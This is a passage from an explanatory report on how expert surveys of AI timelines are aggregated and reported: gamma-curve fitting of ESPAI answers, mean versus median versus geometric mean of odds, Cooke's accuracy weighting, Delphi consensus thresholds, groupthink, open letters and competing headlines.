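The institute tested a version with a section on current capabilities but dropped that section to save respondents' time. If a survey has room for only two questions, the organisers should keep the expert's own probability, which is what readers want to know, and the factual question, which shows whose forecasts deserve trust without relying on the panel's opinion of itself.

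## Combining many answers into one forecast

Grace and colleagues got their 2047 date for HLMI by averaging the curves they had fitted to 1,714 researchers' answers. Another team could have analyzed the same answers in a different but equally reasonable way and reported a different date.

### Fitting a curve to one person's answers

The median answers from people who had to give dates were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. To combine answers like these with those of people who gave probabilities instead, analysts need each person's probability for every year, including years the survey didn't mention.

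Grace and colleagues use a gamma curve, which starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine it: the shape, *k*, controls how slowly the curve starts, and the scale, *θ*, stretches it over a longer or shorter time. (The probability within *t* years is the area up to *t* under the graph of *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), divided by the whole area under that graph.) A computer searches for the shape and scale that give the smallest total squared error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. Here are three curves it might try for this respondent:

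| Curve | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | |
| Shape 1, scale 29 | 15.8% | 49.8% | 82.2% | 95 |
| Shape 1.5, scale 17 | 10.1% | 49.8% | 88.3% | 3 |
| Shape 2, scale 12 | 6.6% | 49.6% | 92.0% | 16 |

The curve with shape 1.5 is close to the best possible fit. It also implies probabilities the respondent never gave, such as 68% within 30 years and 99% within 100.

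Fitting is riskier when all three answers are low. Among people who gave probabilities for FAOL, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 94 matches these almost exactly and reaches 50% after 158 years. A Weibull curve, another common type, matches them about as well and reaches 50% after 142 years. None of these answers is above 10%, so the 50% date comes mostly from the analyst's choice of curve. Both types also climb to 100% eventually, which misrepresents anyone who thinks FAOL may never happen.

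Before fitting anything, Grace and colleagues removed about 1,360 of 17,793 answers (8%) because they were incomplete, had no usable number or gave probabilities that fell over time. Such cleaning usually has a small effect. For example, the team first reported the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2059, and it moved to 2060 after they changed the code and the cleaning.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

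Grace and colleagues average the curves vertically, by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. One could also average horizontally, by taking the mean of the years in which people's curves reach 50%.

Horizontal averaging fails badly for timelines because a few people answer "never", which the team enters as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years among people who gave dates, while the median was 70 years. Fewer than one "never" per hundred answers is enough to produce that mean. In a vertical average, a "never" answer counts as a probability of about 0% in every year of interest, which is why Grace and colleagues found that the exact number they entered for "never" made no difference.

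Averaging horizontally can mislead even without extreme answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but contradicts both. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps substantial probability on both ranges.

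In one real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The mean of their median estimates was 533. Averaging their probabilities instead gave a combined forecast with a median close to the true number, 200.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Suppose ten experts estimate the probability of HLMI by 2050. Six say 80% and four say 5%. The median is 80% and the mean is 50%.

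The geometric mean of odds is a third way to combine the answers. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 80% becomes 4 and 5% becomes 1/19. Multiplying the ten experts' odds and taking the tenth root gives 0.71, which is a probability of 41%.

The three methods respond very differently when some of the answers change:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
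|---|---|---|---|
| six say 80%, four say 5% | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| five say 80%, five say 5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 31% |
| four say 80%, six say 5% | 5% | 35% | 23% |
| six say 80%, four say 0.1% | 80% | 48% | 13% |
| six say 80%, three say 5%, one says 0% | 80% | 49.5% | 0% |

With the median, only the size of the minority matters. The four sceptics could say 5% or 0.1% and the result would still be 80%. But if one optimist switches to 5%, the median drops to 42.5%, and if a second does, it drops to 5%. The mean falls by only 7.5 points each time, because every expert has a tenth of the influence. The geometric mean of odds gives the most influence to whoever is closest to 0% or 100%. A single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, even if the other nine experts all say 80%.

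Forecasters disagree about whether extreme answers deserve this influence. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, the mean of their probabilities is the correct estimate. The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%.

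One reader replied with a simulation in which experts check on the same developing situation at different times. Those who check later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so the geometric mean of odds does better than the mean. The reader also noted that the geometric mean of odds and the median have both consistently beaten the mean on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform.

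The best method therefore depends on why people give extreme answers. On a forecasting platform, someone who says 1% may well have seen news that others missed. An AI researcher who gives FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years has probably rounded down, and has no inside information about the next century. The mean is safer for a survey like that. It also suits a government that multiplies the probability of a disaster by its cost, because the result is then the average of the experts' expected losses.

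Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds on the ESPAI data as it stood, because in nearly every year some of the curves were practically at 0% or 100%. He could get round this only by limiting the extremes. When he raised everything below about 10% to that level and lowered everything above about 90% to that level, the result was roughly the same as the ordinary mean. The same happens in the example of ten experts. If the four sceptics' 5% is raised to 10%, the geometric mean of odds is 49%, almost equal to the original mean of 50%.

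### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. This table compares the original method with the version he prefers:

| Event and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

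(His figure of 2110 for a 50% chance of FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The type of curve made very little difference, which is surprising because many of the gamma curves fit badly. A gamma curve can pass through any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In squared error, this is a miss of only 10 points, but it cuts the chance of a wait longer than 150 years from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

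He tried an error measure that penalises such misses more heavily, several other standard curves, and "flexible" curves that pass through all three points exactly. None of these changed the combined forecast much. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand it. The bad fits also tend to miss the 10% or 90% point rather than the 50% point, which may help explain why the headline date hardly moves.

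Switching from the mean to the median matters much more. Adamczewski doesn't report this effect separately, but his table allows a rough estimate. For 2048, the original curves give about 50% for HLMI and a little under 20% for FAOL, for a mean of about 35%. His median is 20%. For 2103, the original curves give a little under 80% and a little under 50%, for a mean of about 64%, and his median is 80%. The median forecast therefore starts lower and ends higher, with most of the rise in a shorter period. It reaches 80% earlier than either HLMI or FAOL does under the original method. Pooling the two events could not produce that result without the switch to the median.

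Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it for convenience, since it gives the same result whether the experts' curves are combined vertically (by probability) or horizontally (by year). For example, if half of the curves have reached 50% by 2070, then 2070 is the median year for a 50% chance, and 50% is also the median probability in 2070.

Pooling HLMI with FAOL moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, although the other changes may account for a little of the shift. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two events equal weight. Without resampling, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight and the pooled date would have been earlier.

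He pools them because he sees them as two ways of asking about the same event, and because readers will remember only one number anyway. However, the result depends on weighting them equally, which isn't based on what respondents believe. If respondents understood FAOL as something much harder, 2073 is a compromise between answers to two different questions. He also keeps the two answer formats pooled, as Grace and colleagues did.

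Adamczewski is most confident about a change to the chart. Earlier ESPAI charts showed a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves and a narrow band for the sampling error of the average. He replaces these with a wide band that contains the middle half of respondents in each year. For 2048, where his median is 20%, a quarter of respondents give a probability below 1% and a quarter give one above 60%. For 2103, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. He considered a band containing 95% of respondents, but it would have covered almost the whole chart.

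He also advises against reporting only the year with a 50% chance. With two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, readers can at least see that the forecast spans more than half a century.

### When the middle describes nobody

The median can make a divided group look certain. In the earlier example, five experts are each certain of a different arrival date: 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 or 2070. Their median forecast stays at 0% until 2050 and then jumps to 100%. A reader who saw only the median would conclude that the experts were sure of 2050, even though no two of them agree.

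Something similar happens with FAOL. Adamczewski's histograms show how many respondents chose each range of probability for a given year. For 2040 and 2060, most answers are near 0%, and a few high ones pull the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, one group is near 0% and another near 100%, so a median in between matches hardly anyone's answer. For 2500, most people are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived, and a minority of doubters pulls the mean far below the median. A large gap between the mean and the median is therefore a reason to look at the full distribution, though a small gap doesn't rule out two opposed groups.

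Many common charts would hide the two groups. Here are two imaginary panels of 100 experts:

| Answer | Evenly spread | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 20 | 5 |
| 20–39% | 20 | 45 |
| 40–59% | 20 | 0 |
| 60–79% | 20 | 45 |
| 80–100% | 20 | 5 |

A panel with two large camps answering 25% and 75% can have the same median (50%) and quartiles (25% and 75%) as a panel whose answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A box plot draws a box between the quartiles and a line at the median, so the box and line look the same for both panels. A band showing the middle half of respondents, such as Adamczewski's, also looks the same. A histogram or a chart with one dot per expert shows the gap between the camps. The survey of neuroscientists also found two peaks in the answers about brain preservation.

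Each histogram shows only one year, so a timeline survey needs several. Three or four, spaced across the forecast, are enough to show whether the camps persist or merge. The bars should be narrow enough to separate the camps. With only two bars, below and above 50%, the two panels would look identical again.

### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

All of these methods treat experts equally, although some are better forecasters than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method in the late 1980s that tests experts first and then gives the better ones more weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works:

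1. The organisers write calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon know but the experts don't. Recent studies used between 7 and 17.
2. Experts answer these and the questions of real interest in the same way. They usually give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.
3. Each expert gets a score for statistical accuracy, which reflects how plausible their results would be if their stated probabilities were right. With ten questions, a good expert should miss about one range. Missing three or more would happen 7% of the time by bad luck, but missing seven or more would happen about once in 110,000 times.
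4. Each expert also gets a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Otherwise an expert could do well just by giving enormous ranges.
5. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a threshold.

Suppose three experts forecast the chance of HLMI by 2050, and the threshold for accuracy is 0.05:

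| Expert | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 30% |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 62% | 60% |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | 0.003 | 0 | 95% |

With equal weights, the combined forecast is 62%. With Cooke's weights, it is 48%, because expert C's confident ranges kept missing the truth.

There is good evidence that experts differ in statistical accuracy. Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts failed a standard test of it. To check whether the differences were luck, they shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

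It is harder to show that the weights improve forecasts. An early comparison of 45 studies found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Later work set the weights with about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights then beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies according to Colson and Cooke, and in 42 of 49 according to Cooke and colleagues.

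However, much of the benefit seems to come from asking experts for ranges. When Cooke and colleagues compared single best estimates, averaging the experts' medians gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as Cooke's method did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Cooke's weights therefore account for only the remaining factor of about 1.13.

The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one version of the test. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which questions the analysts used. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, far more than any expert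 will make.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tested the method on simulated experts. Choosing the threshold that gave the best score put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing on new questions. Unoptimised weights reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, so they are probably the better choice when using Cooke's method for timelines.

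### Why long-range forecasts are hard to calibrate

Calibration questions must have answers that can be checked within a few years, so they cannot show directly whether an expert is good at forecasting 2060. The organisers have to assume that people who do well on short-range questions also do well on long-range ones. This assumption is plausible when both kinds of question depend on the same knowledge, such as how a known material ages, but more doubtful for HLMI, which may depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

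The choice of calibration questions can also determine which group gets more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in its 2022 tournament on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so weights based on all 38 would favour neither group.

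The experts predicted progress in AI better than the superforecasters did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models went on to achieve in three tests, while the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on those three questions would favour the experts, whose median probability of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

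Relying on the three AI questions alone would be risky. AI did better than most people expected on all three, so someone who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well without knowing much about any of them. By a standard formula, if the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, four questions provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. Each ESPAI respondent forecast just four of the survey's 39 tasks, so the survey can't reliably rank individuals, even after all the tasks have been settled.

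Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing a questionnaire to many experts when the aim is to measure uncertainty. They prefer interviews or supervised meetings, which would be impractical for thousands of researchers. A small panel that answers every month, like LEAP, suits Cooke's method better because its members can build a long record. LEAP's organisers could publish a weighted forecast beside the equal-weight one and, as more questions are settled, check whether the weights improved the forecast.

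## Deciding whether experts agree: thresholds, near-unanimity and group pressure

Forecasts can be combined however much the experts disagree, but saying that the experts agree requires a threshold. The thresholds in use range from a bare majority to 95%. Even near-unanimity can be poor evidence, because the experts may have copied one another or the question may have left little room for different answers.

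### How much agreement is enough?

Some organisations define consensus without a number. The International Organization for Standardization requires general agreement, but not unanimity, with no sustained opposition on important points from any major interested group. Under this rule, it matters who disagrees as well as how many. A proposed product standard with 90% support could fail if the other 10% included every manufacturer of the product.

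Survey researchers usually prefer to set a percentage as the threshold for agreement. The best records of which percentages they choose come from studies using the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often its reasons, and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop senior people from dominating, as they might in a meeting.

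In a 2014 review in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, Ivan Diamond and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it and only 64 did so in advance. The most common definition was the percentage of panellists who agreed, and the median threshold was 75%. Researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus in 86 of the studies, but they had set a threshold beforehand in only 42 of those.

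A team that hasn't fixed a threshold can get 65% agreement and then decide that 65% is a consensus. Saskia Jünger and colleagues therefore recommended in 2017, in guidance for Delphi studies in palliative care, that researchers normally set the criterion in advance. Researchers must still choose which answers count as agreement. Suppose 30% of a panel "strongly agree" with a statement and 45% "agree". The panel meets a 75% threshold if both answers count, but reaches only 30% if just "strongly agree" does. On a panel of 20, one person can determine whether the threshold is met, since 15 people make 75% and 14 make 70%.

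An agreement threshold applies to a yes-or-no statement, but experts in timeline surveys give probabilities, so the organisers must also choose which statement to test. Suppose ten experts put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. All ten agree that the chance is at least 10%, but only three think HLMI more likely than not by that date. An author could truthfully report unanimity or a 30% minority from the same answers. The organisers should therefore fix both the statement and the agreement threshold in advance.

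Delphi also changes the agreement it measures. If support rises from 60% in the first round to 80% in the last, some panellists may have learned from the others' reasons, and some may just have moved towards the majority. Panels don't always converge, and participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament hardly changed their views after months of trying to persuade one another about AI risk. But when a panel does converge, readers also need the first-round answers, because those are the only ones panellists gave before seeing the group's.

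### The case for 95%

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, argues for a much higher standard in his 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*. He thinks people can treat a scientific claim as settled for good when at least 95% of the relevant scientists accept it and their community is large, international and diverse. He argues that claims that met the whole standard in the past have lasted. The rejection of continental drift, which was later overturned, fell short of the standard because it came mainly from geologists in certain countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia, while those in South Africa were more open to the idea.

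Applying such a standard requires measuring agreement across many countries. In June 2023, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues tested a survey for this that takes about ten seconds, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. A coordinator at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed scientists there and asked them to rate one statement on a five-point scale. The statement was that science has "put it beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 20,085 scientists invited, 6,807 (33.9%) answered, more than twice the response rate of the 2023 ESPAI.

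Agreement was 93.2%, below 95% even though the claim was hardly in dispute. Lack of expertise doesn't explain the shortfall, since 93.5% of the physicists agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest several other reasons. Some scientists think that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant explained that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. Others may have clicked carelessly, enjoyed being contrary, or chosen "strongly disagree" because it came first in the list.

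The result also depended on when the team stopped counting. Halfway through, agreement was 95.2%, enough to pass Vickers's threshold. The final figure implies that only about 89% of the people who answered later, after a reminder, agreed. If the scientists who never replied resembled these late respondents, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%. Agreement also fell during a February 2024 survey in which Vickers asked astrobiologists whether at least basic life probably exists beyond Earth. It was 89.7% after two days and 86.5% at the end.

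Agreement that life probably exists beyond Earth came within seven points of agreement about the cause of COVID-19, even though nobody has found such life. The comparison is loose because the statements and respondents differed, but it suggests that a percentage near the top of the scale is, by itself, a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. A survey could include a control statement that is certainly true. If only 93% of respondents accept the control, 90% for the statement of interest is about as high as anyone could expect.

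Vickers's threshold is also hard to apply to timelines. It is based on the historical record of claims for which scientists already had a great deal of evidence. If 95% of AI researchers expected HLMI by 2047, they would be agreeing on a forecast, and there is no comparable record of such forecasts proving correct.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is strong evidence when people have reached the same answer separately. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If 101 experts judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat what one of them said, the majority will be right 60% of the time, exactly as often as that one person. (The first result is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. It also works in reverse: if each expert is right only 40% of the time, a large independent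 majority is almost always wrong.)

Experts who never speak to each other may still not be independent, because they may have had the same teachers, read the same papers or used the same faulty instrument. This is why Vickers asks for a diverse community as well as a high percentage of agreement. A shared mistake is less likely to explain agreement between people who started from different methods and assumptions. The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 ESPAI answered separately, but they work in one field and follow much the same results, so their answers carry less information about the future than 2,778 independent judgements would.

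Dellsén describes a case of false agreement in physics in *Consensus versus Unanimity*. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, "N-rays", which turned out not to exist. Several other French physicists then said that they had observed the rays too, presumably because of Blondlot's standing.

### Can a few dissenters make a claim more credible?

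Dellsén uses such cases to argue that a layperson should often trust a theory more when a few experts reject it than when none do. He reserves "consensus" for the first situation, which is narrower than everyday use, and calls the second "unanimity". For example, about 97% of the relevant papers that took a position on human-caused global warming endorsed the theory, and he thinks this is plausibly better evidence for it than 100% would have been.

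The argument depends on how the experts came to agree. Once a majority had formed, practically everyone else may have adopted its view without looking at the evidence, which Dellsén calls groupthink. Groupthink would usually produce complete agreement, so complete agreement makes it more likely that groupthink occurred. If it did, the experts who joined the majority this way add nothing to the case for the theory.

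He illustrates this with 100 experts, of whom a layperson already knows that at least 51 accept a theory. The layperson thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts judges independently and is 90% likely to be right. The layperson has the strongest reason to believe the theory when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the layperson has only about as much reason to believe it as if 86 did.

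The arithmetic is easier to follow with some simple assumptions about groupthink. Suppose it leads to complete agreement half of the time and to exactly 95 supporters 5% of the time, and that the layperson starts out 50% confident in the theory:

| Experts who accept the theory | Chance of this if the theory is true and experts judge independently | Chance of this under groupthink | Layperson's confidence afterwards |
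|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 18% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 100 of 100 | 0.6% | 50% | 68% |

If 49 independent experts are each right 90% of the time, they will almost never all agree, because every one of them would have to avoid a mistake. When all 49 do agree, groupthink becomes a serious rival explanation, even if it seemed only 1% likely beforehand. Five dissenters are about what one would expect from independent experts, who would almost never produce such a large majority for a false theory.

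Whether unanimity is suspicious depends heavily on how reliable the experts are, and also on how many there are. If each is right 99.9% of the time, complete agreement is normal and raises the layperson's confidence to over 99%, while five dissenters would be very strange. Dellsén accepts this limit and excludes settled matters, such as the rough shape of the Earth. If six of ten experts are known to accept the theory, the other four would often agree by independent judgement, and unanimity would again raise confidence to about 99%. Unanimity alone is therefore no reason to distrust a small panel.

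Dissent also has to come from independent judgement. If a company pays a few scientists to reject a theory whatever the evidence, their dissent doesn't show that the others were free to disagree. Even when dissent is honest, the majority may have relied on shared sources. For example, 95 experts can all have used the same bad data while the other five didn't.

Experts' agreement can also remain informative when they influence one another. *When Consensus Acquits* presents a formal model of a panel that may have been compromised, and distinguishes information cascades from capture. In a cascade, people copy those who spoke first, but the first speakers had looked at real evidence, so the group still tends towards the truth. A captured panel agrees whatever the truth is, so its agreement is uninformative, and anyone who suspects capture should discount a unanimous result accordingly.

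For timeline surveys, Dellsén's argument is most useful as a warning against treating dissent as a defect. The experts in his argument either accept or reject a theory, while ESPAI's respondents give probabilities, which normally vary somewhat. If 500 researchers answering separately all gave the same year for HLMI, the most likely explanation would be that they had all read the same famous forecast.

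*Should We Aim for Consensus?* goes further and argues that demanding near-unanimity from scientists makes their deliberations worse and less transparent. On this view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, and a minority that the others can't dismiss improves that discussion. Scientists can still speak as a group by agreeing on what the group's position is, even if some of them would have preferred another. This is a sensible way to run a committee, but it doesn't help estimate how many researchers hold a view, so surveys still have to count individual opinions.

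### What a consensus statement leaves out

When a committee writes only what all its members can accept, it is most likely to leave out the extreme possibilities. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for this in *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007). The IPCC had just projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists understood the process too poorly to agree on a number. The IPCC disclosed the omission and said it could not exclude larger values, but the range was easier to quote than the caveat.

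The extreme possibilities that a consensus estimate omits matter most to someone building a sea wall. An unlikely sea-level rise of two metres may deserve more attention than the difference between 30 and 40 centimetres. Oppenheimer and colleagues accepted that consensus had helped establish that the climate was changing, but they wanted later assessments to also tell policymakers about extreme possibilities and where panel members had disagreed.

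Expert timelines have tails at both ends. Suppose 90 members of a panel of 100 think HLMI will probably arrive between 2040 and 2080, five think it will arrive before 2032, and five think it never will. The statement "experts agree on 2040 to 2080" would meet the usual Delphi threshold, but a government that needs five years to prepare wouldn't learn from it that some experts expect HLMI before 2032. One sentence giving the early group's view and the number of people who hold it is enough to report it without giving it equal weight.

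### How a question can produce 98% agreement

In *Science at the Frontier*, a survey OpenAI published in November 2026, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of respondents expect AI to increase the rate of scientific discovery in their field. The survey's web page has much the same claim as a heading.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, then estimated how long it would take with AI. Of the 250 people who answered, 244 (97.6%) expected it to come sooner.

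The 98% includes every answer below ten years, whether the respondent expected AI to save a few months on a ten-year programming project or to finish it in a week. The respondents were scientists who used ChatGPT in their work, and only those who believed AI would save no time at all on the project fell outside the 98%.

The estimates themselves are much more informative, because they show where the agreement ends:

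| Expectation about the same discovery | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings it forward | 244 | 97.6% |
| AI brings it forward by at least 3 years | 180 | 72% |
| AI brings it forward by at least 7 years | 54 | 21.6% |

The first statement would pass even a 95% threshold. The second falls just short of the 75% threshold typical of Delphi studies, and only about a fifth of respondents accept the third. The median respondent expected a gain of between three and six years. Another 64 people expected a gain of less than three years, which could mean AI makes very little difference.

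Answers also differed by field. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, reports that 31% of respondents in mathematics and statistics expected the discovery to take three years or less with AI, compared with 28% in computing and 10% in engineering. With only 250 answers spread over several fields, each percentage must be based on a few dozen people at most. But the difference is plausible, since an engineer may have to wait for a prototype however fast the calculations are.

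The selection of respondents probably raised agreement too. They had applied to an OpenAI programme that offers researchers expanded access to ChatGPT, and had then opted into a survey about AI. Scientists who find AI useless had little reason to apply. EconoTimes also points out that the answers are expectations and don't show that AI has sped up any discovery. The answers also don't give a date for any discovery, because the question set the ten-year timeframe.

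A better version would ask about a named discovery, such as a vaccine for a particular disease, and let respondents estimate the time both with and without AI. It would offer "no difference" and "later" as ordinary answers. If the organisers wanted to keep the imaginary discovery, they could tell half the respondents that it would take five years without AI and the other half thirty, to find out how much the expected gain depends on that number. Either way, the headline should state the size of the gain, as in "Half of surveyed ChatGPT users in science expect AI to bring a ten-year discovery forward by three to six years."

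### Why a signed letter isn't a survey

Journalists also cite open letters as evidence of what experts think. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

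The letter's web page doesn't show how many people were invited or eligible to sign, so we can't calculate from it what percentage signed. The 1,171 signatories would be 23% of a group of 5,000, 6% of 20,000 or 0.6% of 200,000. Each size is conceivable, because "employees of frontier AI companies" could mean the researchers who build the most advanced models or everyone on the payroll, including Google's advertising sales staff.

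A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Some people will have disagreed with the letter. Others never saw it, liked the aim but not the wording, or worried about their employer's reaction. Unlike a letter, a survey can separate at least some of these groups by offering "disagree" and "don't know" as answers.

Signing is also public, so signatures aren't independent of one another. An employee who sees the chief executive's name on the list may find it easier to sign, or may feel pressure to. If a company's leaders didn't sign, its employees could feel pressure not to sign either. Anonymous answers avoid most of this problem.

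The comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* show that its signatories don't all want the same thing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, and would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that people must coordinate to slow a deadly race in order to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic stresses American support as a matter of liberty and prosperity. The letter asks only for the tools to control the pace, and says that society "may need the option to buy time". Reporting that 1,171 AI employees want a slowdown now would therefore overstate what they signed.

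Unlike an anonymous survey, a letter shows that identifiable people endorsed a particular text. The signatories here included several of the industry's most senior researchers, which is enough to refute a claim that nobody inside the companies takes the issue seriously. If every signature is genuine, the letter also shows that the text had at least 1,171 supporters.

To find out how common the view is, someone could run an anonymous survey of a random sample of technical staff at the same companies, asking whether they agree with the letter's request, disagree or have no opinion. A second question could ask whether they would support using the tools to slow development this year. With 400 answers, the sampling error would be at most about 5 percentage points either way. Non-response could still bias the result, but readers would know how many people had been asked.

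## Reporting the majority and the minority

Whoever reports a survey has to choose which results go in the headline. In the 2023 ESPAI, most respondents expected more good than harm from advanced AI, but most also saw a real chance of disaster, so either a reassuring headline or an alarming one would have been true.

### Opposite headlines from one survey

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

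These groups overlap. Someone who answers 20% for extremely good, 40% for good, 20% for neutral, 12% for bad and 8% for extremely bad belongs to both. In fact, 48% of the optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, which is enough to work out roughly how the whole sample divides:

| | At least 5% for extremely bad outcomes | Less than 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes more likely than bad | 33% | 35% | 68% |
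| Everyone else | 25% | 7% | 32% |
| Total | 58% | 42% | 100% |

A third of respondents were both hopeful and worried, so a report that divides people into "optimists" and "pessimists" leaves them out. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Other questions in the same survey would support further headlines:

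| Possible headline | Result behind it |
|---|---|
| Most AI researchers expect advanced AI to do more good than harm | 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad |
| Most AI researchers see a risk of catastrophe | 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5% |
| Most AI researchers blame fears about AI on misunderstandings | 55% of the 671 people asked said misunderstandings of AI research explained people's concerns "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" |
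| Most AI researchers want more work on AI safety | 70% of the 1,329 people asked wanted society to give it higher priority |

Each of the four is a fair summary of one question, except that "AI researchers" should be "respondents". Someone who read only the second would form the opposite impression of the field from someone who read only the third.

Small changes in wording also distort results. Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists gave human extinction a "non-zero" chance. The real figure, 48%, is the share of optimists who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes in general, with extinction as an example. The share above zero must be larger, since 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome.

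Opposite headlines can also come from different kinds of question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not", because only 3% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named existential risk as their main worry. Many others may also be concerned about it. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, more than 30% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for each one, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals. False information ranked first, with 86%. In both surveys, researchers worried more about other things.

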